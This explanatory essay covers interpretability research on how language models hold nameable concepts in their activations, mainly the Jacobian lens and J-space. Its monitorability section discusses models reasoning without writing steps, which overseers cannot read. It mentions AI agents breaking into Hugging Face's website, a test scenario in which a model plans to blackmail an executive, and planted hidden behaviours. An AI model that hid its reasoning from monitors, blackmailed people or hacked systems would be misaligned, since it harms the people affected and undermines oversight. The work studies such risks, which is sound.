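# Verbalizable and Non-Verbalizable Representations in Language Model Reasoning

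## Words, tokens and activations in a language model

A language model takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Everything it does between input and output is arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Some of these vectors are verbalizable representations. When one is present, the model is disposed to say a matching word if the occasion arises, though it may never arise. Other vectors carry information that shapes the output but are not tied to words in this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an experimental paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines how much of a model's reasoning depends on verbalizable representations.

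One prompt from the paper is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude may have represented "spider" in a form it could have said, first working out which animal spins webs and then recalling how many legs that animal has. But it could also have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the number eight from its training text, and answered without representing "spider" as an intermediate step. Both processes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's vectors.

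### From text to vectors and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines as words or word-fragments. The model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Many common words are a single token, while others are split into several. For example, the last two tokens of "crookedly" are "ook" and "edly" in the Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

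Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that design in a way that makes its internal traffic easy to follow. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on the vectors (GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers). Each layer takes the current vector at a position in the text, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream, and every position has its own. At the top of the stack, the residual stream is therefore just a sum:

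final vector = embedding + everything that the layers have added.

An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer and one position. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information this way, clearing space for others.

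Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Each layer has many small units called attention heads, which work in parallel. A head takes a weighted average of the activations at the current and earlier positions, passes it through two fixed matrices, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. At position i, the head adds W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the activation at position j and A_ij is its weight in the average. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head takes from the activations and how that information is represented in the output. The other part of each layer, a block of artificial neurons called the MLP, processes each position separately.

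The last step leads back to words. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by this matrix gives every token a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. (A rescaling step comes before the multiplication; it makes no difference here.)

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". On the spider prompt, it would have to predict the next token from the word "is" alone. Even in a full-sized model, the vector at "is" starts out encoding little more than the identity of that word. Attention has to bring in all the information about webs and legs, and the model has to compute the answer at that position, or on the way to it, by the last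 layer.

A model has a finite number of layers, which limits what it can do without writing. Attention lets later positions use what the model has computed at earlier ones, but only from the next layer upwards, so a result that first appears at layer 60 cannot be used by layer 10 at any position. Once the model produces a token, however, that token joins the input and enters at the first layer. Writing down an intermediate result therefore lets the model use all its layers to work on it.

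### Concepts as directions

Where in an activation would one look for "spider"? Probably not in any single number. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so the individual coordinates have no special standing. Most researchers look for directions instead. On this view, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each with a strength:

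h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is the direction for one concept, or "feature", and most of the strengths are zero at any moment. The inner product of h with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more than d concepts. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the vocabulary alone has more tokens than the space has dimensions. The directions must therefore overlap, so reading one concept also picks up some of the others. This arrangement is called superposition.

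*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions to illustrate how a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose red, blue and green are represented by vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is −½, so if only red is present, at strength 1, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −½. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the colour exactly. If red and blue are both present at strength 1, each is still recognisable, but its reading falls to ½. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Overlap is therefore tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same tradeoff in trained toy networks, where a nonlinear readout suppresses the small and rare interference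 but also shrinks the true values somewhat.

We know less about how far this picture holds for large models than its popularity suggests. The 2022 paper studied very small networks and called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that later research has also found meaningful features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The picture is still good enough to work with, and it implies that an activation containing "spider" also contains much else. An experimenter who pushes the activation along the spider direction also slightly changes every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

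### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Suppose someone finds a direction that reliably signals "spider" while the model is processing the prompt. What has that person learned?

Such a readout is called a probe. The simplest probe is a single direction p. The experimenter takes the inner product of p with an activation and checks whether the result is high. One way to build a probe for a concept is to collect prompts that hint at it through different cues and ask different questions about it, average their activations, and subtract the average activation from prompts about many other concepts. What remains should be what the prompts about this concept have in common.

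A successful probe shows that the information is present, meaning that an outsider with the right direction can recover it, but not that any later layer does. Levine illustrates the general point with smoke. Seeing smoke is evidence of fire because the two go together, but filling a room from a smoke machine need not start a fire. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, compares a representation that is merely present to a scoreboard, which tracks the game without affecting it.

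To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change part of an activation, run the remaining layers as usual, and see whether the answer changes. A swap is an intervention of this kind that replaces one concept's component of the activation with another's and leaves the rest unchanged. If a swap changes the answer to one expected for the new concept, later layers were relying on that component.

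Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment in which reading a model's activations and changing them gave different results. They gave Claude short passages in a language that the text never names, such as Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, a method that finds, for each token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say it now or later. "Spanish" appeared at comparable rates in all four tasks, so the readout did not distinguish between them. Then they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. Across eight passages, the model named the wrong language on essentially every trial, and its answers to the questions that depend on the language changed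 to match, with Victor Hugo in place of García Márquez. But it still continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence appeared in it.

So the same readable "Spanish" mattered for two of the tasks and hardly at all for the other two. The model must still have used the fact that the passage was in Spanish when continuing it, since it could hardly have written Spanish otherwise. It must have got this information from somewhere the swap did not reach. The exact source is uncertain, but the swap covered only the positions of the question, so attention could have brought the information forward from the passage, in verbalizable form or in some other. When an intervention has no effect, this is much stronger evidence about the component and positions that were changed than about the concept as a whole.

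For the spider prompt the result was positive: with "spider" swapped for "ant", the answer became "6".

### Written, verbalizable and non-verbalizable reasoning

People who discuss what a model "thinks" often run together things that the spider prompt can keep apart.

The model might write, "The animal that spins webs is a spider, and a spider has eight legs, so the answer is 8." This written reasoning is usually called chain of thought, and anyone with access to the text can read it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down one's working in a hard maths problem, and adds that the notes are not a complete record of what goes on inside the model.

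Or the model might answer "8" at once, while its activations contain a component that disposes it to say "spider" and the later layers use that component to get the number of legs. This is silent reasoning in verbalizable form. The word "spider" does not appear in the text, but someone with access to the activations and a suitable method could find it. Anthropic's summary makes the same distinction between the written scratchpad and what the Jacobian lens detects, which stays in the activations and need not be written out.

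Or the model might, again without writing anything, get from webs and legs to "8" through vectors that have no tendency to make it say "spider" in any context. This is silent, non-verbalizable reasoning. Even the best method for listing the words the model is disposed to say would miss this step.

A model can have a verbalizable representation of a concept without ever producing the word, as in the spider case. A non-verbalizable representation can also stand for a concept that has an ordinary name, such as "Spanish", because the model may hold the same information in another form that does not dispose it to say the word. Whether a representation is verbalizable depends on the model, not on whether the language has a word for the concept, and it can differ from layer to layer.

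The popular term "neuralese" further blurs the distinction between unwritten and unreadable reasoning. Hashim explains it as reasoning that models do "in their heads", in a form that people cannot reliably understand or monitor, which suggests that any unwritten reasoning is unreadable. The spider prompt is a small counterexample, because the model does not write the intermediate step, but the Jacobian lens still reveals the word for it.

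### Why overseers care

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been an unusually good source of such evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, watching it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. When AI agents broke into the website of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to do it, according to Levine.

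The method works only to the extent that models write down the reasoning that matters. Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Later evidence supports their warning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems of about 6 minutes.

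Those minutes measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model computed. They show that models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, and there are reasons to expect more of it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. The paper rightly calls this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because it does not tell us what form the unwritten steps take. If the steps pass through verbalizable representations, an overseer who can inspect activations may be able to recover them as words, much as the Jacobian lens recovers "spider". Otherwise, the overseer could recover every verbalizable representation and still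 miss the step that decided the answer.

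## What makes a representation verbalizable

A verbalizable representation is one whose form disposes the model to say a matching word, though perhaps not until much later. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. When Claude was partway through writing "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers. Claude had not written "orange", and its next token was "edly", but its activations contained a vector that makes "orange" more likely across a wide range of texts.

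A verbalizable representation need not match a word the model has already said or the one it will say next. An outside probe can also decode information that is not verbalizable. When Claude read past-tense sentences, the score of a probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The activations encoded the tense, but not in a form that inclined the model to name it.

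*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines verbalizable information as what a model does not output but could output if asked. This definition is useful but slightly too broad. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a past-tense passage, "past" never appeared in the lens readout. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as Claude read. Claude could presumably have named the tense in the first case if asked, but only because the question would have changed its activations. The lens measures the form of the vectors a model currently holds, which is narrower than everything the model could put into words with a different prompt.

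A person's ability to describe a representation doesn't show that it is verbalizable either. Researchers often break activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large dictionary of directions, many of which a person can interpret. One such direction in Claude becomes active at the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. A person can easily describe this direction, but the words the lens associates with it are unrelated to page ranges.

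### How the Jacobian lens works

To measure a disposition to speak, start with the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The later layers carry the change upwards and attention carries it to later positions, so the final residual stream shifts a little at position t and at the positions after it. For a small δ, the shift at position t′ is approximately linear:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

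The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian, which has d rows and d columns in a model with d dimensions. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit change in coordinate j of h. Multiplying the shift by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the change in each token's score.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things together. On the spider prompt, pushing the activation towards "spider" raises the score of "8", because the later layers are working out a number of legs. On a prompt about what is hiding in the shed, the same push would raise the score of "spider" itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over source positions, over the positions from there onwards, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text:

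J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Averaging shrinks an effect that depends on one kind of question, because that effect appears in few of the terms. It preserves the effect the vector has across most contexts, which amounts to a general disposition to say a word.

To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

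lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's rescaling step. Sorting the result gives a ranked list of tokens.

The formula also assigns each token a direction. If u is the token's row in W_U, its score before rescaling is u · (J h), which equals (Jᵀu) · h. The vector v = Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that v is the direction in which a small change to h most increases the token's score, averaged over contexts, because the average of many gradients is the gradient of the average.

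The published code differs slightly from the formula. It sums the later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Neither choice seems to matter much. If all prompts have the same length and all pairs of positions count equally, a sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes. Gurnee and colleagues also got fairly consistent results when they counted only the current position, counted only later ones, or held attention fixed. The computation is heavy, with d backward passes for each prompt, but researchers need to do it only once per model.

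### A lens for three words

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of three words. At the top layer, the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (0.6, −0.8) for "ant". Halfway up, the model stores "spider" along the second coordinate, so an activation that contains only "spider" is h = (0, 1).

Suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates in nine contexts out of ten, turning (a, b) into (b, a). In the tenth context, a question about legs, they turn (a, b) into (b, a + 2b), because the answer for a spider is now "eight". The average over the ten contexts turns (a, b) into (b, a + 0.2b).

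The activation h therefore becomes (1, 2) under the Jacobian of the legs question alone and (1, 0.2) under the average. Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

| Readout of h = (0, 1) | spider | ant | eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_U applied directly to h | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Jacobian of the legs question only | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Average over ten contexts | 1 | 0.44 | 0.2 |

The average Jacobian ranks "spider" first. The Jacobian from the legs question alone ranks "eight" first, because it reflects what the model does with "spider" in that question. Applying W_U directly also ranks "eight" first, but only by coincidence, because the coordinate that represents "spider" halfway through the model is the one that represents "eight" in the final layer.

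### The J-space

In the last row of the table, "ant" ranks second, although h has no "ant" component. The J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0.2) for "eight" and (−0.8, 0.44) for "ant", and "ant" ranks second because its vector overlaps with the one for "spider". Real readouts have the same problem on a much larger scale.

For an inventory of the concepts in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a few J-lens vectors that together approximate it:

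h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least zero and k usually no more than 25.

In the toy model, one vector is enough. The activation is exactly 1 times the vector for "spider", so "ant" drops out.

The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can equal. With k = 1, the toy model's J-space consists of three half-lines from the origin, one for each word. An activation of (0.5, 1) lies on none of them. Its nearest point in the J-space is (0, 1), which is its J-space component, and the remainder is (0.5, 0). An activation of (0, −1) has no J-space component because it points away from every word. With larger k, the J-space consists of cones, one for each choice of k words.

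The limit on k is essential because a real model has more tokens than dimensions, so enough of its J-lens vectors, with positive or negative coefficients, can typically add up to any activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the J-space a "reportable subframe", meaning a selected part of the larger, overlapping set of directions that the model uses.

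Researchers can use the same vectors to edit an activation h. To swap word s for word t, they make the two J-lens vectors the columns of a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates c along them, exchange the two coordinates to get c′, and replace h with h + V(c′ − c). Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the toy model changes the coordinates from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the activation to (−0.8, 0.44). The lens then gives "ant" a score of 0.83 and "spider" 0.44. In a real model, the swap doesn't change the part of the activation that lies outside the plane of the two vectors.

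### Other ways to read an activation

Researchers had been reading words out of middle layers for years before the J-lens. The logit lens applies W_U directly to the activation, which is equivalent to setting J to the identity matrix. The tuned lens instead uses a linear map and a constant offset, trained for each layer to predict the model's final output.

The logit lens and the tuned lens have different faults. In one test, the model had to give the colour of a planet that the prompt did not name. Going up through the layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down. The tuned lens gave "red" from just over a third of the way up onward. It is trained to anticipate the answer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

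Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate. The J-lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The tuned lens is best at predicting the model's next token. The J-lens, a tool for finding what a model is disposed to say, is worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network.

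Sources differ on how much the J-lens improves on earlier lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for interventions. That seems too strong, because on two-step questions, ablating the direction either older lens gives for an intermediate still disturbed Claude's output about half as much as ablating the J-lens direction. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is more measured, calling the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. The gain may also depend on the model, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the results on a much smaller and older one.

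Other methods produce free text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The first writes a description of the activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. These methods can express relations and long phrases that a list of tokens cannot, but they can also invent content. Because the autoencoder's two models train together, the first model can add an ungrounded detail to the description and the second can learn to use it. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The J-lens can produce a list that is hard to interpret, but it has no separate language model that could add plausible but false explanations.

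### Whether models report what the lens reads

Gurnee and colleagues tested the link between the J-lens readout and what Claude says by asking Claude to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout. When the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

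This does not show that the J-space is special, since some other direction might affect the answer just as much. So the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

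The researchers repeated the swap with the J-space component and the remainder separately, scaled to the same size. The new item entered Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with pure J-lens vectors. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers clamped the J-space coordinates, so it had acted through those coordinates.

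The experiment scaled both components to the same length. It shows that the J-space component is far more effective for its length, but the percentages do not measure how much each component contributes at its natural size. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so the J-space component, with 6–7% of the variance, is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component.

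A second experiment looked at words that Claude was not about to say. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They then wrote the start of Claude's reply, claiming that it had detected a thought. When nothing had been implanted, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", which had already appeared in the readout during the user's message. Claude may have been reading its answer from its own J-space at those earlier positions.

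The researchers added a single J-lens vector, such as "lightning", across the user's message, and Claude named the added concept in the majority of trials. It said "lightning" only at the point in its reply where the thought belonged. The J-space component of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as well, while the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. Attention appears to carry the information forward. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy J-lens vectors between positions cut the rate of reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no such drop.

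Because the reply opened by claiming that Claude had found something, the experiment shows only which concept Claude names when it has to name one. It doesn't show whether Claude can notice that something has been added.

### How much the J-space holds

The J-space component is a small part of an activation and combines only a few J-lens vectors at a time. Gurnee and colleagues approximated an activation by adding J-lens vectors until another one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they reached this point after a median of about 25 vectors. Together these explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

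A single thought can account for many of the top 25 tokens in the readout. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers also gave it lists of 80 words and, at each comma, counted how many of the words appeared in the top 25 tokens of any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, however long the list grew. At a single layer, only one or two were. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet reached. This suggests that the model was representing the category through its members rather than remembering 80 separate things. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after one colour.

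*No Space Like J-Space*, a commentary on the paper, reports that Dehaene also says the 25 or so active vectors represent perhaps six distinct concepts, because the vectors overlap. Even that number depends on the counting rule, which pools several layers and includes any word ranked in the top 25.

The kind of content also matters. When Claude was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it represented both at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When it was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, it rarely represented both at the same token. If one was present, the other was also present in 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a shuffled comparison. The computed answer still reached the top five somewhere in the reply in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

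All these figures are for one position in the text. Attention can fetch information from any earlier position, so a small J-space at each position does not mean the model has a small memory overall.

### What the lens cannot read

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts take several tokens. "Blackmail" appears in the readout as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. If no word comes close to a concept, the lens may scatter it over many tokens or miss it.

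A list of tokens also has no grammar to show who did what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts* (2026) tests whether the readout records this information and finds that variations of the same sentence give approximately the same top concepts, which don't distinguish the one who acts from the one acted on. For example, the readout for "the manager deceived the auditor" would look much like the readout for "the auditor deceived the manager". The model may well still distinguish the roles, but represent them somewhere else or in a form that these directions do not capture.

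The readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these layers contain nothing verbalizable or whether the lens cannot read them because a single averaged matrix has to approximate nearly the whole network.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, from August 2026, favours the second explanation. The R-lens differs from the J-lens only in how the backward pass treats certain nonlinear steps. For instance, it treats the denominator of each rescaling as a constant, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first gives it at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage grows with model size and is absent in the smallest models. On 30 two-step questions, ablating the R-lens direction for an intermediate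 answer reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens direction in nearly all the models.

An early readout of "Japan" at the word "sushi" does not show that the model has begun to work on its answer, because the word could bring up that association whatever the question is. The ablations are better evidence because they show that the early directions matter to the answer. The improvement has a theoretical drawback, since the R-lens no longer averages true derivatives and its vectors are therefore no longer exactly the directions of steepest increase. But both lenses read the same activations, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model's forward computation and vocabulary are also the same for both.

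Other refinements are meant to remove noise from the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a small share of position pairs produces most of the Jacobian's energy, and proposes using only those pairs. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices using weights chosen so that the lens reveals known intermediates on practice questions. It also uses the same kind of backward pass as the R-lens.

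Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the J++-lens on small models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. When they decoded the changes in the models' weights, a word naming the behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Decoding changes in activations gave mixed results. Researchers can test such claims with the matched J- and R-lenses for eight openly available models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

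### From tokens to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues offer two partial remedies for the limit to single tokens. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The researchers run the model on the passages and average its activations at the last position. They subtract the overall average and correct for the directions in which activations vary anyway:

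t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for word w, μ the average over all words, Σ the covariance of the activations, and λ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The resulting direction best separates passages leading up to w from all the others. Under certain idealised assumptions, it approximates the J-lens vector.

The template lens can read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude says "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German", but swapping the two names' first-fragment vectors from the J-lens does not. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens predicts what comes next and sometimes skips to the answer. It also requires choosing the vocabulary in advance.

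The oracle lens removes that last restriction. An oracle model proposes a set of short phrases for an activation, and a second model turns each phrase into a template vector. Training rewards the oracle when a combination of these vectors comes close to the original activation. Unlike the reader in a natural language autoencoder, the second model stays fixed while the oracle learns, so the two cannot develop meanings for the phrases that only they share. The researchers suspect that this makes invented content less likely. The phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations, after a correction that evens out the directions.

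In a test scenario where a model finds grounds for blackmailing an executive, the J-lens gave only "black", while the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These phrases restore some of the grammar that a list of tokens lacks, but that grammar is not necessarily reliable, because the reward depends only on how well the vectors rebuild the activation. If two phrases with the roles reversed had nearly the same vector, the reward would barely favor the correct one.

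### The charge of circularity

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Erik Hoel objects to the basic method. The J-lens measures how strongly activations influence output, averaged over contexts, which Hoel calls "smeared reportability". The paper finds that the J-space has the properties of a global workspace, the brain's supposed system for making information available to many processes at once. But in Hoel's view, the properties it keeps from that theory are those that go along with reportability anyway. He asks how reportability could not involve internal reasoning or generalisation. If the measure and what it is supposed to track both come from report, no experiment can show them to disagree, and the J-space becomes unfalsifiable as a test of consciousness.

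Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They make separate claims about reasoning, and the objection applies more strongly to some of their results than to others.

Some results follow, or nearly follow, from the construction. At the last layer J is the identity, so the readout has to agree with the model's output. Swapping in the "Rugby" vector makes Claude say "Rugby" because Gurnee and colleagues chose that vector for raising the score of "Rugby", and they say they expected some such relationship. The remainder's 5% is also partly expected, because fitting the J-space component leaves a remainder roughly at right angles to the chosen J-lens vectors. Its average first-order effect on those words is therefore close to zero by construction. The experiment shows that this linear average predicts well what a highly nonlinear model does under large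 changes in a particular context, which the construction did not guarantee.

The finding that J-lens vectors are "broadcast" is also open to Hoel's objection. The block of artificial neurons in the next layer amplifies these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens tends to pick out directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions. A method that selects for growth will find vectors that later layers amplify, so the amplification is weak evidence for a special workspace.

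Swapping "spider" for "ant", by contrast, reveals something about the model that doesn't follow from how the vectors are defined. The "spider" vector is defined as the one that makes the model say "spider", with no reference to legs, yet swapping it also changes the model's answer about the number of legs. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect models to store intermediate steps as directions anyway, since the residual stream is the only path from one layer to the next. But the direction that later layers use to look up the number of legs could have been quite different from the one that makes the model say "spider".

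The swaps on Spanish passages also answer Hoel's rhetorical question, because they showed that a model can be ready to report a concept that plays no detectable part in its current task.

The experiments can also fail. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words in questions about numbers, none of the 48 swaps produced the expected answer at normal strength. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reran eleven families of the original experiments on three openly available models, two of which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Different families succeeded on different models. If the results simply restated how the lens works, they should have been similar across all three.

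Evidence that does not depend on any lens is still scarce. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) provides a little for a related method, which reads out what a model associates with the name of a person or thing. The study had a model write freely about each subject and counted how often a given fact came up. Across 14 types of fact, the lens tended to reveal more often those that came up more often, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Improved lenses may make the problem worse. Unlike the original J-lens, the J++-lens has weights chosen to reveal intermediates, so its success at revealing them is partly built in.

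## What it means for a computation to need a nameable concept

Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This seems to imply that some kinds of thinking need verbalizable representations. A claim of need, such as "Claude must represent 'spider' to work out the number of legs", can be about one prompt, a task, a whole class of models, or what any transformer could do. Evidence for one of these claims may barely support the others.

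### Four strengths of "must"

The weakest claim is that the model would not have answered "8" to one particular prompt without its "spider" component. To support this claim, a researcher has to disturb that component on that prompt and show that the model no longer answers "8". This doesn't show whether the model needs the component for a differently worded prompt, because the model may have memorised the answer to one wording and have to work it out for the other.

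Testing a claim about how one model does a task takes many varied prompts, and the evidence is a rate. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept in two-step factual questions for another, 70% of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new concept. The other 30% are hard to interpret, because Claude may have answered those questions without the intermediate concept, or the swap may have changed the wrong direction.

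To extend the claim to any model trained in a similar way, researchers have to repeat the experiments across model sizes, training runs, companies and designs. Gurnee and colleagues checked their key results on three Claude models. They also found that a base model, trained only to predict text, already has a J-space that affects its answers, so the later assistant training is not the only cause. The sample is narrow, and attempts to repeat the experiments on other companies' models have had mixed results.

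One proposed explanation for why training favours verbalizable intermediates is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format already aligned with the vocabulary is convenient for later steps. If so, models that also generate images might develop a visual component in their workspace, which researchers could test. But convenience would explain only a preference for verbalizable formats and would not rule out others.

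The strongest claim is that no transformer of a given size could do the task without representing a nameable concept. Experiments can refute this but not establish it, because they only show what training happened to produce. Establishing it requires a proof about what the architecture can compute. The claim is false for the spider prompt alone, since a network can store a direct association from webs and legs to "8", and a large enough network can do the same for any finite list of questions. There are limits on how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence before it writes something down, but they do not concern whether the intermediate vectors dispose the model to say a word.

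### Changing one part and holding the other

To test a claim about a prompt or a task, split an activation into a verbalizable part m and a remainder r, and write the output of the later layers as f(m, r). Let m′ and r′ be the values of the two parts in a different run, say on a prompt about ants. There are then two effects to measure:

effect of m with r held fixed = f(m′, r) − f(m, r)

effect of r with m clamped = f(m, r′) − f(m, r)

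A swap approximates the first effect, but the experimenter constructs m′ instead of copying it from a real run. Ablation removes m and gives f(0, r).

This is a form of mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines the total effect in a language model as the change in the output when the whole input changes. The indirect effect is the change in the output when only the activation at one place in the network is set to its value under the new input.

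Clamping matters because a real model has many layers, and r at one layer can influence m at the next. If an experimenter changes only r and the answer changes, the new r may have acted directly, or later layers may have used it to write "ant" back into m. Holding m at its undisturbed value in all the later layers rules out the second explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the remainder of a concept's vector, 28% of answers flipped, but only 6% did when they also clamped the J-space coordinates.

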